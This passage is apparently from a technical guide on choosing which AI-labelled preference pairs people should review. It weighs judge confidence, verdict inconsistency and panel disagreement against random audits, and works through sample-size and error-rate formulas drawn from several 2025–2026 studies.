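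A developer can't tell in advance which kind of task it has. Lin and colleagues suggest testing the available models on a small human-labelled sample, then using the most accurate as the labeller and the second most accurate as the critic. Their experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking of particular critics is out of date, but testing on a small sample is still a cheap way to choose among current models.

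### Other signals for choosing pairs

A developer can get a model's stated confidence at no extra cost and use it to sort pairs, but not to predict how many labels will be wrong. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found that more confident answers to multiple-choice questions were usually more accurate. But on a benchmark with images, all eight models they tested were overconfident, by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by up to 60 points for others.

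A developer can also measure a judge's uncertainty by how often its verdict changes, rather than by the confidence it states. The developer runs the same judge ten times on each pair, with the answers in both orders, and sends people the pairs on which the verdicts split six to four. This finds pairs where a small change alters the verdict, but it misses systematic errors, which produce the same wrong verdict all ten times. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this in the Skywork project by sampling several models repeatedly and merging their verdicts. They did this to decide labels, so their work doesn't show how well inconsistent verdicts identify errors for people to fix.

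Disagreement between unrelated models can reveal a confident judgement that only one of them makes, but its value depends on which disagreements people review. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, at least one judge dissented on 681 of 1,000 items, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of those, or 37 per cent. The majority was wrong on 28 per cent of all items, so people reviewing every split would have found errors only modestly more often than people reviewing items at random. Near-even splits would be fewer but would probably contain a higher share of errors.

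In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) used a small set of human-checked pairs to learn where an AI judge tends to agree with people, then asked people about the uncertain pairs. They tested this method on real human preferences between chatbot answers. On coding questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 63.6 per cent of pairs. The full method raised this by 3.3 points, and the same method with randomly chosen human checks raised it by 2.8. Most of the gain therefore came from applying people's labels to similar pairs rather than from choosing which pairs to show them. In a version that left part of the system untrained, random choice raised agreement by 2.6 points, compared with 1.2 when the method chose the pairs.

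*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an uncertainty-based method, using DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on the models' own answers. The chosen pairs did not consistently improve win rates, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. The method did prevent some training runs of the small Gemma-2B from collapsing.

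This result is weaker evidence against targeting human labels than it looks. Models supplied all the labels, so no person was correcting an AI judge's mistakes. The method also picked prompts on which the model's answers varied a lot, but then took the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Those are the clearest pairs, whereas RLTHF sends people the doubtful ones. The experiment does show that an uncertainty score needs to be compared with random selection before a developer spends money on it.

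A simulation in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) supports targeting close pairs. They ranked 100 items of known quality using simulated comparisons, choosing pairs with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. This value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item has a 90 per cent chance of winning. With random pairs, the usual Bradley–Terry method needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better than their method did with fewer than 2,500. But each item was compared many times, so every result helped to rank the others. Most preference datasets compare two answers to a prompt only once, so a close result gives much less information about the rest of the data.

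### Confident errors and random audits

All of these signals share a serious weakness in that confident errors never reach a person. In the opening example, the 1,000 doubtful pairs contain 500 wrong labels, while the other 9,000, which nobody checks, contain 1,500. The unchecked errors may be more harmful because they are more likely to be systematic.

In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, a 2026 paper on matching merchants to database records, two AI judges set aside 367 cases for human review. At least one judge already had the right answer in 358 of them. But the accepted set contained 46 wrong "no match" labels. In 43 of those cases, neither judge had proposed a record, so a person who reviewed only disagreements would have missed them. Two more models got 22 of the 46 right between them, and all four models got the other 24 wrong.

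A larger panel reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 items but were wrong on about 29 of them, because models share errors. Lin and colleagues found that on most tasks the labels became fully correct only when people reviewed all of them.

The remedy is to reserve a fixed share of human labels for pairs drawn at random from those the selection method did not choose. Suppose the developer keeps 200 of its 1,000 labels for this audit and uses the other 800 on doubtful pairs. If people are right 90 per cent of the time, labelling the doubtful pairs adds a net 320 correct labels and labelling the random ones adds about 15. The total gain is about 335, compared with 400 if all 1,000 labels went to doubtful pairs.

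How large the share should be depends on what the developer wants to learn. To estimate the error rate among the passed-over pairs, the 95 per cent margin is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the error rate and n the number of audits. In the example, 1,600 of the 9,200 remaining labels are wrong, or 17 per cent, and 200 audits would give a margin of about 5 points. Halving the margin takes 800 audits.

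To discover a kind of error the developer hasn't thought of, it needs enough audits to meet at least one example. If that error affects a share f of the pairs, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), or roughly 3/f.

An error that affects 2 per cent of pairs takes about 150 audits to find, and one that affects half a per cent takes about 600. With 200 audits, a developer will probably find any error that affects at least 1.5 per cent of pairs, which here means about 140 wrong labels. One example may not reveal the pattern, so it is worth auditing similar pairs before dismissing it as a fluke.

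Ordinary human labels make poor audits without a correction. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with the model on about 24 per cent of the passed-over pairs, although only 17 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the person's errors are independent of the model's, the developer can recover the true rate from

error rate = (disagreement rate − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1),

which gives (0.24 − 0.10)/0.80, or about 17 per cent. If people and the model make the same mistakes, this will be too low. Test results, experts or another outside criterion are safer where the developer can afford them.

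An estimate of overall accuracy has to weight each group by its size, as in the test on agreed and disputed pairs. Without the weights, the 1,000 pairs that people see would give an error rate of about 43 per cent instead of 20.

Sampling at random within each confidence band can make the audit slightly more precise. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers, Choi and colleagues got a typical error of 2.5 points from 200 labels when each band's share of the labels matched its share of the data. Simple random sampling would have given about 2.8. Taking equal numbers from every band gave 4.6, because most answers were in the high-confidence band, which received too few labels.

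Having another model do the audits saves less human labelling than it seems to, because people must first measure that model's own error rates. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels this would take for 56 pairings of a checking model with a model being checked. Only six pairings needed fewer labels than having people audit the answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84 per cent of the time, yet using it as the checker would have taken about four times as many human labels as having people check a random sample.

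The audit can be part of the labelling itself. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that adjusts which items people check as results come in and lets the developer stop at any point without invalidating the estimate. In simulations, its guarantees held even when every judge failed together on about 8 per cent of the items. The guarantees depend on randomness in the audits, not on the judges' accuracy, so bad judges only increase the number of human labels needed. The simulations covered audit rates around 5, 10 and 15 per cent, and the relative savings in human labels were largest at the smallest budgets.

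A random audit is more useful for measuring errors than for training at full statistical weight. If a pair had a 2 per cent chance of review, an unbiased estimate has to count its correction 50 times. Lin and colleagues used such weights to train a classifier on the car photographs, some of which had almost no chance of review. Its accuracy fell to 12 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for training on the model's labels alone. When they reviewed the most suspicious labels and gave every label ordinary weight, accuracy was 86 per cent. The developer can also give the audited pairs ordinary weight in training, and use the errors the audit finds to choose the next pairs for people to label. For example, if the model labelled seven pairs about drug doses confidently but wrongly, the next batch should include the other pairs about drug doses, even those the model labelled with high confidence.
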